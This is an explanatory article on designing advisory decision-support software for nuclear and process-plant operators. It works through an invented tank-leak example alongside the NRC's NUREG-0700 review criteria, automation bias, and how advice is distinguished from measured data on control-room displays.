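# Designing advisory decision support for human operators

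## What is an advisory system, and what does its operator do?

An advisory system is software that analyses a situation and offers a trained person a diagnosis, prediction, warning or recommendation, but leaves the decision to that person. For example, the traffic collision avoidance system on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and, when two aircraft are converging, recommends a climb or descent, which the pilot may follow or decline.

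Engineers have wanted something similar for nuclear control rooms for over forty years. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Thomas, Boring and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1982 study in which the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, envisioned 14 computerised functions for managing plant disturbances, such as finding the cause, predicting how the disturbance would spread and choosing the best corrective action. Operators had to combine a control room's many indications in their heads, sometimes under time pressure, and largely still do. According to the paper, US plants put their effort into crew training and protocols instead of these functions, partly because the computers of the time were barely capable of them.

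### Operators, data and advice

An operator is the person who monitors a process or a case and is responsible for the decision, such as a reactor operator, pilot, air traffic controller or clinician. Primary data are instrument readings or direct observations that no system has yet interpreted. Advice is any diagnosis, prediction, warning or recommendation that a system offers and the operator may decline. An automatic reactor shutdown may inform the crew, but it is not advice because they cannot decline it. The interface is the set of displays, controls and dialogue through which the operator works. US nuclear guidance uses the term "computerized operator support system" (COSS) for software that helps operators assess a situation and plan a response. Thomas and colleagues treat "operator advisory system" as a synonym and add that such software is "not an extension of the control system".

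In an invented example, a water tank in a process plant feeds several outgoing lines. An automatic controller keeps the tank 60% full by adjusting a make-up valve, which admits fresh water to replace whatever leaves. For hours, 4.0 kilograms per second flow in, and the meters at the far ends of the outgoing lines show a total outflow of 4.0. Then the make-up flow rises to 5.5 over twenty minutes, while the metered outflow stays at 4.0 and the level still reads 60%. On a nearby screen, an advisory system reports a probable leak in line B and recommends isolating the line by closing its valve at the tank.

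The arithmetic behind the diagnosis is a mass balance:

rate of change of water in the tank = make-up flow − metered outflow − leak

The controller holds the left-hand side at zero, so the leak must equal make-up flow minus metered outflow, or 1.5 kilograms per second. The level gauge is working but doesn't reveal the leak, because the controller keeps the level constant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this problem in guideline 9.1-1 of its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700 Revision 3, 2020). As long as the automation can pump in enough water, the level holds and the operators may not know that anything is wrong. Once it can't, they have to work out quickly whether the controller or the tank has failed.

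In the invented plant, the level, the flows and the valve positions are primary data, while "probable leak" and "isolate line B" are advice. The operator must decide whether to act on the advice, which could be wrong. The make-up meter may have drifted upwards, or a technician may have opened an unmetered sampling valve on purpose. The level gauge may have stuck, in which case the missing water is still in the tank and the tank is filling. Isolating line B also has a drawback, because the pump it cools would have to stop.

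### Where advice enters the work

*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) divides operators' work into four main stages, plus the supporting work of finding and arranging information on screens. This division underlies much of the NRC's human-factors guidance.

Monitoring and detection means extracting information from the surroundings to check whether the plant is operating correctly. Here the advice is a warning. The standard automation is an alarm system, but Thomas and colleagues want software that detects an anomaly earlier, while it is still hidden in the noise of an instrument signal, before an operator could see a trend and before the signal reaches any alarm limit. In the tank case, this is when a person or a system detects the make-up flow.

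Situation assessment means judging whether current conditions are acceptable and, if not, finding out why. Advice at this stage is a diagnosis or a prediction. In the Idaho design, the first step is to determine whether the apparent fault is real or comes from a failed sensor, and only then to determine which fault would explain the readings. For the tank, the first step would be to check the make-up meter against another measurement.

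Response planning is deciding what to do. Nuclear plant operators rely on written procedures for much of this. A computer-based procedure system can read plant data, work through the logic of each step and recommend a course of action, such as "Isolate line B."

Response implementation is carrying out the plan, in this case closing the valve. A system that only advises has little to do here except name the next action. Afterwards it can check whether the make-up flow matches the metered outflow again. That check is part of monitoring, so the stages form a loop.

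Crews do not always diagnose a disturbance before acting on it. The NRC notes that emergency procedures let operators act without a diagnosis, provided that they recognise the conditions for entering the procedure. An adviser that offers only diagnoses may therefore help less in an emergency than in the slower, more ambiguous upsets that come before one.

### How much does the machine do?

The stages show where a piece of automation fits in the operator's work, but not how much of the work it takes over. The NRC guidelines contain two different scales for this.

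The older scale applies to computer-based procedures. O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler, in *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures*, describe an earlier version of it, which they based on several such systems in operating plants or training simulators. It sorts each function into one of four classes:

- **Manual:** the operators perform the function with no help from the system.
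- **Advisory:** the system gives advice only. It may advise starting Pump A, but it does not start the pump.
- **Shared:** the system and the operators both perform the function. The system might monitor a process but lack the instrument for one valve's position, which an operator then supplies.
- **Automated:** the system performs the function without direct intervention, with or without notifying anyone.

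The classes apply function by function, so a single product can be automated in one respect and advisory in another. The NRC's table marks the advisory class "not applicable" for every monitoring and situation-assessment function, and allows it only for planning and implementation. The guidelines explain the exclusion for monitoring on the grounds that a system either can monitor a parameter or it cannot. The exclusion seems odder for assessment, since the same document describes support systems that diagnose faults and issue warnings. It is probably there because the assessment functions in this table are mostly narrow matters of procedure, such as whether a step is complete. Diagnosing a leaking tank takes more open judgement, and since the operator may reject the diagnosis, it counts as advice in the sense defined above.

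The second scale covers nuclear plant automation in general.

| Level | What the automation does | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Nothing | Perform all tasks by hand |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform some tasks by hand |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Monitor closely, approve actions, may intervene |
| 4. Operation by exception | Runs essentially alone unless specified circumstances arise | Approve critical decisions, may intervene |
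| 5. Autonomous operation | Runs entirely alone; operators cannot normally disable it | Monitor, and back it up where necessary, feasible and permitted |

The tank's level controller sits somewhere near the bottom of this table, but the adviser is harder to place. Level 1 doesn't fit because it means no automation, and the adviser automates the diagnosis even though it never touches a valve. Level 2 is the closest fit, since the software diagnoses and the operator acts. However, Level 2 would also cover a machine that closes half the valves itself, and an adviser is meant to close none. Level 3, operation by consent, resembles advice in that a person says yes first, but the automation then performs the action, whereas an operator who accepts advice still has to carry it out. If the diagnosis itself counts as the task, the adviser completes it unprompted, which looks more like Level 5.

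The scale fits advisers poorly, largely because O'Hara and colleagues set out to fit nuclear applications to a "levels-of-control framework", and an adviser controls nothing. They also treated the level of automation and the function it serves as independent dimensions, and describing an adviser takes both. The adviser in the tank case, for example, does nearly all of its own assessment, recommends a plan and has no part in implementation. Other scales make more room for advice. The ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank defined in 1978, reproduced in Dawes (2020), include lower levels at which the computer offers options or suggests a single one. The NRC guidelines avoid the problem by giving support systems nine criteria, separate from those for Levels 2 to 4.

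Real products also move between categories. The prototype that Thomas and colleagues built at Idaho National Laboratory recommends a procedure and can then, on the operator's command, run a sequence of its steps automatically. It is an advisory system until the operator gives that command, when it switches to operation by consent.

A level of automation also leaves some of a designer's questions unanswered. According to EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the researcher David Kaber lists among the criticisms of such scales that they do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex process control, agree with Kaber that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are a decent vocabulary for what the software does, but weak grounds for predicting how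 a crew will use it.

### Three kinds of adviser

An expert system reaches conclusions by applying explicit, stored rules. One rule for the tank might be to suspect a leak if the level is steady and the make-up flow is rising but the metered outflow is not. PRODIAG, the diagnostic program intended for the Idaho prototype, is a more general expert system. It treats pumps, valves and heat exchangers as sources or sinks of mass, energy and momentum, reduces sensor signals to rising, falling or unchanging trends, and traces an imbalance back to the component that could have caused it. An engineer can read the rules and challenge them. The danger is that the rules leave out something an operator would have considered, which the NRC calls underspecification. The tank rule has this fault because it omits the sampling valve.

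A trained classifier gets its behaviour from examples, whereas traditional software, as the NRC notes, follows specific instructions written by a programmer. Developers might give the classifier thousands of simulated tank histories labelled "leak", "meter fault" or "normal" and adjust its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. It then assigns new histories to the same categories, usually with a score. How well it does this depends heavily on the examples. AFTR-MSET, the Idaho project's data-driven method for spotting failed sensors, is a related method that estimates what the sensors should read and identifies those whose readings differ. Thomas and colleagues attribute false alarms in methods of this family partly to algorithms that cannot extrapolate and partly to a lack of guidance on what training data would be adequate. Bye (2026), however, argues in *AI and Operational Boundaries*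 that engineers can to some extent validate that a trained algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and so can treat it much like ordinary deterministic software.

A language-model adviser generates its output with a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce likely continuations. Designers can supply it with retrieved procedures and live plant data. For the tank, it could write a paragraph on possible causes, cite the leak procedure and answer the operator's follow-up questions, none of which the other two kinds do easily. Bye, who works at the Halden research project in Norway, considers using language models to interpret floods of alarms, explore possible causes of a failure and present final diagnoses, but does not settle which of these they should do. His main worry is hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false or baseless.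 He remarks that answers that are right 94% of the time may be good enough for some applications, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. The 94% is illustrative, and the comparison is rough because an operator stands between the advice and the plant. How much protection the operator provides depends on whether he or she can tell bad answers from good ones.

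### Relying on advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, or to miss problems that the system does not flag. In the tank case, an operator might close line B because the screen recommends it, without checking the flow readings. The operator might also overlook the rising make-up flow because the adviser gave no warning, perhaps since nobody had connected the adviser to that meter.

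The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is a behavior influenced by trust, which is an attitude. Bye points out that a person can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always correct, which is known as miscalibrated trust. O'Hara and colleagues describe well-calibrated trust as knowing when to rely on the automation, when to watch it more closely and when not to use it at all.

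A simple count of how often operators agree with the adviser cannot measure appropriate reliance. In another invented example, an adviser gives 100 diagnoses, of which 94 are right. One operator accepts them all. Another rejects four of the six wrong ones but also ten of the right ones. The first operator makes the correct call 94 times and the second 88 times, so the first looks better despite catching none of the adviser's errors. Which operator a plant would prefer depends on the consequences of the errors, which can range from needlessly stopping a pump to leaving a real leak to grow until the make-up valve can open no further. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both the share of right advice that operators follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject.

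## What do human-factors reviewers check?

Human-factors reviewers compare a design with a written list of characteristics that a good interface should have. They can start when there is only a style guide, a mock-up or a prototype, whereas measuring how often operators follow right advice and reject wrong advice takes a trial with a working system. For US nuclear plants the list is NUREG-0700, which has nine entries specifically on operator support systems.

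### Criteria, not requirements

Nuclear regulators began this kind of checking after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a poorly designed control room contributed to the operators' errors. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission then made every plant review its control room, according to O'Hara's *Advanced Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline* (1994). The Electric Power Research Institute later examined 25 of those reviews and counted 4,345 discrepancies, about 174 per plant. The largest group, 1,085, involved displays.

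Each entry in NUREG-0700 has a number, a title and a review criterion, which is usually one sentence describing a characteristic of the interface. Many entries also have notes or examples, and a code at the end identifies the source document. The NRC states that a criterion "is not a requirement" and that reviewers may accept a design that departs from one. Only laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders are legally binding.

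One reason for this leniency is that the same list has to apply to very different control rooms. O'Hara illustrates this with a guideline on ordinary capitalisation, which came up at an expert workshop as an example of excessive detail. The guideline hardly matters in a control room with little text on its screens, but it affects how easily crews can read emergency procedures from a monitor.

Reviewers can judge how serious a departure is by using a set of general principles, of which the 1994 version lists 18. One is that a system should process raw data into a directly usable form but keep the raw data accessible for confirmation. If the tank adviser cannot print its analyses, it departs from one of the nine criteria, but a reviewer might well accept this if the crew can call up the same record on another screen. The reviewer would have a much better reason to object if the adviser hid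 the make-up flow after announcing a leak.

A design can meet every guideline on the list and still mislead its operators. O'Hara recommends combining guideline reviews with other methods, such as dynamic performance tests.

### Following the reasoning

The first of the nine criteria, 9.7-1, is that users should be able to understand the logic of the system's analysis. According to the NRC, operators who understand a system accept it more readily and can supervise it and evaluate its output. In the tank case, the mass balance is easy to follow, but it covers the tank and all its outgoing lines together, so it cannot show that the leak is in line B. The system must have used other evidence to locate the leak, such as a pressure drop in that line. A reviewer should check that the display shows this step, because without it the operator cannot judge the part of the diagnosis on which the recommendation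 depends.

Under Criterion 9.7-3, which covers explanation, the system should provide its rules, knowledge base and solutions to the problem on request, and should respond when the user asks for clarification. For the tank, the reviewer would ask why the adviser reports a possible leak and expect to see the rule, the readings that satisfied it and the stored list of lines connected to the tank. An operator who knows the plant might then notice that the list leaves out the sampling valve, an error the software cannot detect.

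A similar entry in the guidelines for automation in general, 9.3-6, is more specific about content. At a minimum, operators should get answers to "what" questions: what a message means, what event led to the present state and what the consequences of an event are. The tank operator would want to know what happens after line B closes, and a useful answer would mention the pump that the line cools. The NRC adds in a note that operators who cannot understand the basis of a recommendation "will not use it". Automation bias suggests that some may use it anyway, so a reviewer shouldn't take willing use as a sign that the explanations work.

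The user should control how detailed an explanation is (guideline 9.7-4), and a long explanation should begin with a brief version (guideline 9.3-7). The tank adviser might first show one line, "make-up exceeds metered outflow by 1.5 kg/s", then the trends that support it, then the full rule. The reviewer would check that an operator in a hurry can stop at the first line and that nothing essential to the decision appears only in the full rule.

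Criterion 9.7-2 applies only when a system has more than one way of solving a problem. The user should then be able to choose between them. For the tank, one strategy is to look for leaks straight away, and another is to rule out faulty instruments first. An operator who distrusts the make-up meter should be able to select the second. The NRC's examples also include software that reverses the usual roles by assessing the operator's own plan and recommending revisions. If the operator proposed to close line B, such a system might recommend starting a standby pump first.

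### Certainty and its limits

Under 9.7-5, the interface should show how certain the system is that its analysis is correct, and why. The NRC's example is a number between −1 and +1, where −1 means absolute certainty that something is false and +1 means absolute certainty that it is true. The tank adviser might show +0.8 for its diagnosis of a leak.

The rationale is more useful than the number. Suppose both flow totals in the invented plant are accurate to within 2%. The make-up reading of 5.5 kilograms per second could then be wrong by 0.11 and the outflow reading of 4.0 by 0.08, so ordinary measurement error could explain at most 0.19 of the missing 1.5. The remaining explanations are a badly drifted make-up meter, a stuck level gauge or an open sampling valve. A reviewer would want to see reasoning like this beside the +0.8, because it gives the operator three things to check.

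Criterion 9.7-5 covers whether the system displays and justifies its certainty, but not whether the certainty figure is accurate. A system could meet it with figures that are consistently too high. To check the figures, an evaluator would need a set of past or simulated cases to see whether diagnoses rated +0.8 proved correct more often than those rated +0.5.

Under criterion 9.7-6, the system should alert the user when a problem is beyond its capabilities and, where possible, identify the knowledge or rules it lacks. The tank rule works only while the level is steady. During start-up, when the crew fills the tank on purpose, make-up flow exceeds outflow even without a leak. A reviewer could run that case and look for a message that leak diagnosis is unavailable because the adviser has no rule for a changing level.

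The sampling valve is a harder case because the adviser has no data on it and cannot distinguish an open valve from a leak. Such software can warn only about limits its developers anticipated. A reviewer who tests 9.7-6 using only the developers' list of cases will therefore learn little about the dangerous cases, and should also ask operators to suggest some.

Under general automation guideline 9.1-9, the interface should show how reliable the automation is in the current situation if its reliability varies. The NRC's example is a colour code that is green when conditions match those the automation was designed for, yellow when they deviate and red when operators can no longer rely on it. This reliability is different from certainty about a particular diagnosis. An adviser in unfamiliar conditions could still calculate +0.8, and a yellow marker would warn the operator to discount it. Another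 general guideline, 9.3-8, calls for a warning when plant conditions fall outside the range in which the automation performs reliably, and that range is a practical basis for setting the colours. For the tank, it might be the range over which the make-up meter is accurate.

### Keeping a record

The last three criteria concern the records available after an analysis. Under 9.7-7, the system should show the rules it used and link each one to the question or conclusion it produced. Under 9.7-8, users should be able to retrieve earlier exchanges quickly. Under 9.7-9, they should be able to print screens, data, consultations, rules and tested hypotheses.

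Suppose the adviser reports the leak shortly before a shift change. The outgoing operator asks about the sampling valve, learns that the adviser has no data on it and sends someone to look. The incoming operator needs to see that exchange at once, without having to repeat the questions. A week later, an engineer asks why the adviser attributed the leak to line B. A list of rules would not be enough, because the rules make sense only with the readings that triggered them, and the readings will have changed. The printout criterion includes the "data employed during a consultation", so a reviewer can ask whether somebody could reconstruct the whole diagnosis from the printout.

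Paper still works when the computer fails, and the NRC applies this argument to computer-based procedures. One of its examples is a system that prints a status sheet every minute so that the crew can find its place in the paper procedures if the screens fail. A reviewer could reasonably accept an independent electronic record instead.

### Guidelines from elsewhere in NUREG-0700

The NRC classes operator support systems as a type of automation, so reviewers can apply criteria beyond the nine. Under 9.1-4 to 9.1-6, the interface should show the automation's current goal, the process and reasoning it is using, and its inputs, including their quality.

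The inputs are probably the most valuable of these for the tank. A display might list the make-up meter, the outflow meters, the level gauge and the pressure in line B, and mark the make-up meter "no second measurement available". The operator could see immediately that the diagnosis depends on a single instrument. An operator who thought to look for the sampling valve would also see that it is missing from the list. The goal display would show whether the adviser is looking for leaks at all, which matters because a blank screen means little if leak detection is off. The process display might show that the adviser averages flows over ten minutes, which would explain why it has not yet responded to a change.

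Guidelines 9.8-3 and 9.8-4 cover how the automation's interface fits into the main one. Both interfaces should use the same names, abbreviations, symbols and design conventions. If the adviser's "line B" were "cooling supply 2" on the control panel, an operator could close the wrong valve while following correct advice. The NRC also wants the information well integrated, so that operators spend less effort moving between displays. Taken too far, this would make advice look exactly like instrument readings, so the designer also needs to make the two visibly different.

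The nine criteria contain nothing explicit about checking a diagnosis against the plant or overruling it. For that, a reviewer has to borrow from the chapter on computer-based procedures:

- **8.2.1-3:** the system should analyse procedure steps in a way that is consistent with how users analyse them, so that they can judge whether its recommendations are acceptable.
- **8.2.1-4:** users should be able to verify the system's assessment of plant status, including readings, equipment status and the logic of each step.
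- **8.2.1-5:** users should be able to override any information, calculation, evaluation or assessment.

These entries were written for procedure software, but an adviser that recommends "Isolate line B" does much the same job. Suppose the leak procedure requires a check of whether make-up flow exceeds metered outflow, and the software displays "yes". The operator has just found, by comparison with a portable meter, that the make-up meter reads too high. Reviewers should check first whether the operator can open the readings behind the "yes", and then whether the operator can change the answer and have the procedure continue from the corrected one. If the software only lets the operator dismiss the message, the wrong answer may still determine which steps come next.

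Under another entry in that chapter, 8.2.3-2, the system should alert users when their actions conflict with its evaluations, but the alert should not discourage them from acting. The NRC recommends training so that users aren't reluctant to go against the software. This recommendation is unusual in an interface guideline, but an override button is of little use if the crew feels unable to press it.

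### Where the nine criteria come from

According to the source codes, 45 of the automation chapter's 58 guidelines come solely from O'Hara's 2015 report, *Development of NUREG-0700 Review Guidance for Automation Systems*. All nine support-system criteria come from the second volume of *Advanced Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 1994). The three procedure guidelines come from a 2000 report on computer-based procedures by O'Hara, Higgins and Kramer.

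The 1994 volume had 18 guidelines for "knowledge-based systems", a term that covers expert systems. Nine of them became the present criteria, four moved to other parts of the automation chapter, and one on planning aids is now a note. The other four have no direct successor in the chapter. One of these was that the system should alert users if critical information arrives while they are busy using the system. Such an alert would matter to an operator reading a long explanation as the tank level begins to fall. The NRC may have dropped this guideline because alarm systems already provide such alerts.

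The wording of the surviving criteria also changed between the NRC's 1994 text and the 2020 revision:

| Subject | 1994 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (9.7-1) | Support should match users' own strategies and mental models | Users should be able to understand the logic |
| Planning (9.7-2) | The system should provide planning aids | Planning aids are examples of what it could provide |
| Explanation (9.7-3) | The system should explain its rules at any point | The system should provide its rules on request |
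| Rules used (9.7-7) | The system should record every rule automatically | The rules should be available to the user |

Most of these changes make the criteria easier to meet. The first is the most important. Its newer wording allows a wider range of software, because an operator may understand a method without reasoning that way. The older idea remains in procedure guideline 8.2.1-3, which calls for methods consistent with the users' own.

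The evidence behind the 1994 text is thinner than its place in a nuclear review might suggest. All 18 guidelines appear to carry the source letter A, which O'Hara assigns to DoD-HDBK-761A, a 1990 US Department of Defense handbook on management information systems, the software organisations use to keep records and produce reports. The criteria for nuclear control rooms therefore came from a general military handbook on a different kind of software.

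To choose such sources, O'Hara searched for efforts to write guidelines, found more than 50, and judged the documents on two criteria. A document had "internal validity" if its individual guidelines were based on research, with references a reader could trace, and "external validity" if independent experts had reviewed it. Documents that did well on both became primary sources. O'Hara acknowledged that the ratings were partly a matter of judgment. He also rated whole documents rather than single guidelines, so the handbook's good rating does not show that any experiment supports a particular criterion, such as the one on certainty.

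His team then evaluated the collection through a development test, a field test with experienced reviewers and a workshop of outside experts. The experts considered the sources appropriate but found about 1,900 guidelines too many for practical use, and the team cut the number by roughly 40%. These exercises tested the guidelines as a tool for reviewers. They did not compare operators whose adviser met the criteria with operators whose adviser didn't.

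O'Hara wrote that the availability of validated guidelines for knowledge-based systems was "limited", as was industry's experience using such systems. He gave the subject second priority for further work, behind alarms, computer-based procedures and interfaces to automation. Procedures got new guidance in 2000 and automation in 2015, but the criteria for support systems are still based on the 1994 text.

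It is still sensible to want any adviser to show its inputs, explain its reasoning and admit its limits, and the tank case gives practical reasons for each. But these criteria rest on expert agreement, so a developer who departs from one for a good reason is not contradicting an experimental result. Their age is another reason for care. O'Hara's report is more than three decades old, and he himself left out documents from before 1980, partly because computer technology had changed so much in the following decade that many of the older guidelines no longer applied.

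### Where nuclear regulators stand on AI

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper setting out principles for AI. Principles can help a developer organise a project, but a reviewer examining an advisory system's screen needs more specific guidance.

The NRC's recent human-factors work is mostly about reactors that run with fewer people or with people further away. Its *Research Information Letters* (2026) include one on remote operation, published in April, and one on autonomous operation, published in May. Their titles suggest that the work on remote operation is further along, since that letter offers a technical basis and recommendations for guidance, while the other assesses what technical basis the NRC would need. A third letter, on function allocation (deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines), may bear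 more directly on advisers. As of 27 August 2026, the NRC's list gave no publication date for it.

*Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* is at a similarly early stage. It surveys public information on planned reactors with high levels of autonomy to help find where the NRC may need new or updated review guidance. It does not assess whether existing guidance is adequate, which later reports may do.

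The NRC's *Me, Myself, and AI*, a 2026 conference session, was about how AI supports remote and autonomous operations. The programme included a talk by Stephanie Morrow, a human-factors psychologist at the agency, on human-factors considerations for AI in nuclear power operations.

The NRC has also changed its binding regulations. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, report that it finalised Part 53 this year, a licensing rule for advanced reactors that is meant to work for any reactor technology. Section 53.730(a) explicitly requires human-factors engineering. The NRC is developing a companion rule, Part 57, for microreactors and other designs where an accident would have limited consequences. Applicants must comply with a regulation, whereas they can argue against a review criterion, but a general duty to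 apply human-factors engineering does not specify what makes a good adviser.

An NRC reviewer would probably still start with the nine criteria. If an adviser has features that nobody foresaw in 1994, the reviewer can turn to the general principles, which the NRC recommends for novel designs that the detailed guidelines do not cover well. One example would be an adviser that generates a new explanation each time and has no stored rules to display.

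## How should advice be kept apart from measured data?

During the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979, the operators mistook a command for a measurement. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened when the pressure rose, as designed, but then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost over a third of its water, much of it through that valve.

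The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light could not have revealed a repeat of that failure, because a stuck valve gets the same signal to close as a working one.

The crew had better evidence in the temperature of the drain pipe into which the valve discharged. One emergency procedure treated a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor remembered readings of around 230°F, and the plant's records show that they reached 285°F. He attributed the readings to heat left over from the valve's brief opening, and the operators were also used to high readings because of a small leak. They therefore discounted a real measurement that correctly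 indicated an open valve, probably in part because the light seemed to contradict it.

The light was one of several causes. The President's Commission also blamed deficient training, and the operators misinterpreted an accurate reading. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, was high, so they thought the whole system had plenty of water. In fact, steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. Marking each signal correctly would have dealt with the light but not with this mistaken inference.

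Guideline 1.1-15 in the NRC's NUREG-0700 addresses the problem with the indicator light at Three Mile Island. Displays should show the actual status of equipment when the task requires it, and should make clear whether they are showing that or "demand status", meaning what the controls have ordered. The guideline's source reference traces it to the 1981 edition, published two years after the accident. For the leaking tank in the invented plant, the screen should distinguish "close command sent to line B valve" from "line B valve closed". The second message requires a position switch on the valve. An adviser needs the same distinction in its inputs. If it reads the command signal and reports that line B is isolated, it repeats the Three Mile Island error.

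### From reading to recommendation

Under guideline 14.3-1, operators should be able to tell whether a displayed value was typed in, measured directly by a sensor, "derived" or "synthetic". A derived value is one that a sensor could have measured but that the software calculated from other sensors, such as the flow into a tank calculated from the change in its level. A synthetic value, such as a mass balance, is one that no sensor could measure and that can only be calculated.

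An adviser adds forecasts, diagnoses and recommendations, so a designer needs a longer list of information types. Each type in the table below depends on an assumption that the operator may want to question. The prediction is based on the assumption that the make-up valve can pass at most 8.0 kilograms per second. Make-up flow rose by 1.5 kilograms per second in twenty minutes, and at that rate it would rise the remaining 2.5 and reach the valve's limit in about another 33 minutes.

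| Type | Example from the tank | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Make-up flow is 5.5 kg/s | The meter works |
| Validated | A portable meter confirms the 5.5 | The two meters do not share a fault |
| Calculated | 1.5 kg/s is unaccounted for | The sum includes every metered flow |
| Predicted | The make-up valve will be fully open in 33 minutes | The flow keeps rising at the same rate |
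| Inferred | Line B is leaking | No other cause fits the evidence better |
| Recommended | Isolate line B | Stopping the leak is worth stopping the pump that the line cools |

The order is only approximate. For example, a forecast that starts from a diagnosis can be no better than the diagnosis. The NRC's derived and synthetic values both belong under "calculated". The NRC says the overall status of a safety function may be synthetic, so a reviewer might stretch that term to cover a diagnosis, but a recommendation fits none of the four sources.

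The NRC describes several ways to validate a reading. A range check catches an instrument whose reading is impossible. This check has to come before any averaging, because averaging a good flow meter's reading of 5.5 with a dead meter's zero gives 2.75, a believable flow that neither meter measured. Software can also compare instruments that measure the same thing, or use known physical relationships between different quantities. In a reactor, for example, it can calculate the coolant flow from the power and the rise in coolant temperature, then compare the result with the measured flow.

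For the tank, the known relationship is the mass balance. Validation software that checked whether inflow equalled outflow would flag the make-up meter as faulty because its reading was 1.5 too high. But that discrepancy is also the evidence for the leak, and the software would discard it as a bad reading. The meter needs a check that does not depend on the tank being sound, such as a second meter or a comparison with how far the make-up valve is open.

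The NRC guidelines say that operators should see whether a value is valid, invalid or unvalidated, where "unvalidated" means that the software could not perform the check. Trained operators may still find an unvalidated reading useful if they know its status. If validation fails, they should be able to open the individual sensor readings and find the faulty one. The guidelines also list "numerical estimate" as an example of a quality indicator but do not explain whether this means an estimated value or a number expressing the value's quality, so a designer who uses the phrase should specify which is meant.

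NUREG-0700's guidelines on data quality are easy to miss because they are in the last chapter, on degraded interfaces and instruments. The introduction to the display chapter names data quality as an important consideration, but that chapter's guidelines cover only related matters such as how often, how promptly and how accurately values appear. The data-quality guidelines have a firmer basis than the nine support-system criteria. Most of them are based on peer-reviewed NRC research that drew on standards, empirical studies, plant operating experience and actual failures of digital instruments.

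### Marking the difference

The most basic way to separate advice from data is to reserve part of the screen for it. Under guidelines 1.5-1 and 1.5-2, each function should have a standard place across displays, and the areas for data, control options and instructions should be visibly distinct. None of the nine support-system criteria requires advice to look different from data, but advice such as "Isolate line B" is close enough to an instruction that a reviewer could apply 1.5-2 to it.

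Within its area, each item needs a label that names its type, such as "calculated" or "predicted". Labels take time to read, so a visual code helps too. Colour is a poor choice for the main code because control rooms already use it to show the state of equipment. A dashed outline around anything that no instrument measured would avoid this conflict. On a trend graph, the line could be solid up to the present and dashed afterwards. For automation that can run simulations, the NRC similarly recommends that the operator start a simulation with an explicit command and that the output then look different, for example with a blinking "Simulation" symbol.

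Guideline 1.1-21 calls for time information wherever the operator needs to judge how current a display is. Advice needs two times, one for the readings and one for the analysis. Suppose the adviser averages flows over ten minutes, and make-up flow climbs steadily from 4.0 to 5.5 over twenty minutes. At the end of the climb, the meter shows 5.5 and the adviser shows about 5.1. Both are correct, but an operator who sees the two values may reasonably suspect a fault. Labeling the adviser's value "average, 14:22 to 14:32" would prevent this.

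Quality marks should carry through every calculation, so that a conclusion based on a doubtful reading doesn't look reliable. The NRC warns that data from a faulty sensor can spread into a synthetic value and distort its meaning. If the make-up reading is unvalidated, the 1.5 kilograms per second is unvalidated too, and so is any diagnosis that depends on it.

Finally, each item should link to whatever produced it, as guideline 1.1-24 recommends for supporting information generally. An operator who selects the 1.5 should reach the two flows, and from there the individual meters. The link is probably the most useful of these marks to an operator who has doubts, because it leads to a reading that the adviser did not produce.

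### The case for separate panels, and its cost

*HSI Architecture*, an unsigned page in an unreviewed wiki about AI advisers in control rooms, proposes the strictest separation. It calls for separate display areas or panels for AI content, with distinct colours and borders, an "AI Advisory" label on everything the AI generates, and no mixing of AI output with direct instrument readings. The page has no regulatory force, but it describes visual distinction as a safety requirement because operators may unconsciously give AI recommendations the same authority as instruments if the two look alike and appear in the same place.

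By contrast, the NRC guidelines favour integrating automation displays with the main interface and using the same conventions in both. In an example under guideline 1.1-42, advice appears on a flow diagram of the plant, which might show the message "Possible Pressure Valve Failure" beside a graphic indication of the problem. A designer who followed the wiki page would have to move that message to another panel.

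Display research explains the drawback of moving advice away from measured data. In *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, Wickens and Carswell (1995) review experiments from aviation, graphs, display layout and decision aiding, and argue that displays used for the same task or mental operation should be close together in perceptual space. Several NRC guidelines apply the same idea. Information that operators must compare or combine should appear close together on the screen, with similar formats and physical dimensions. Information that they must combine should also share a colour code.

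Wickens (1990), in *The Integration of Complex Information from Auditory and Visual Channels Under Stress*, describes integrated displays as suited to information that people have to combine, and separate displays as suited to information that they process independently. A pilot judging whether the aircraft is about to stall has to combine several flight readings and benefits from seeing them together, while a pilot who only wants the airspeed is better off with a display that shows nothing else.

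To check a diagnosis of "probable leak in line B", an operator has to compare it with the make-up flow, the outflow and the pressure in the line. If the advice is on a panel across the room, the operator has to remember it while looking for the three readings, and may not bother under time pressure. Strict separation could then encourage operators to accept advice uncritically, which it is meant to prevent. But when an operator is only watching the tank level, a paragraph of advice beside the gauge is clutter.

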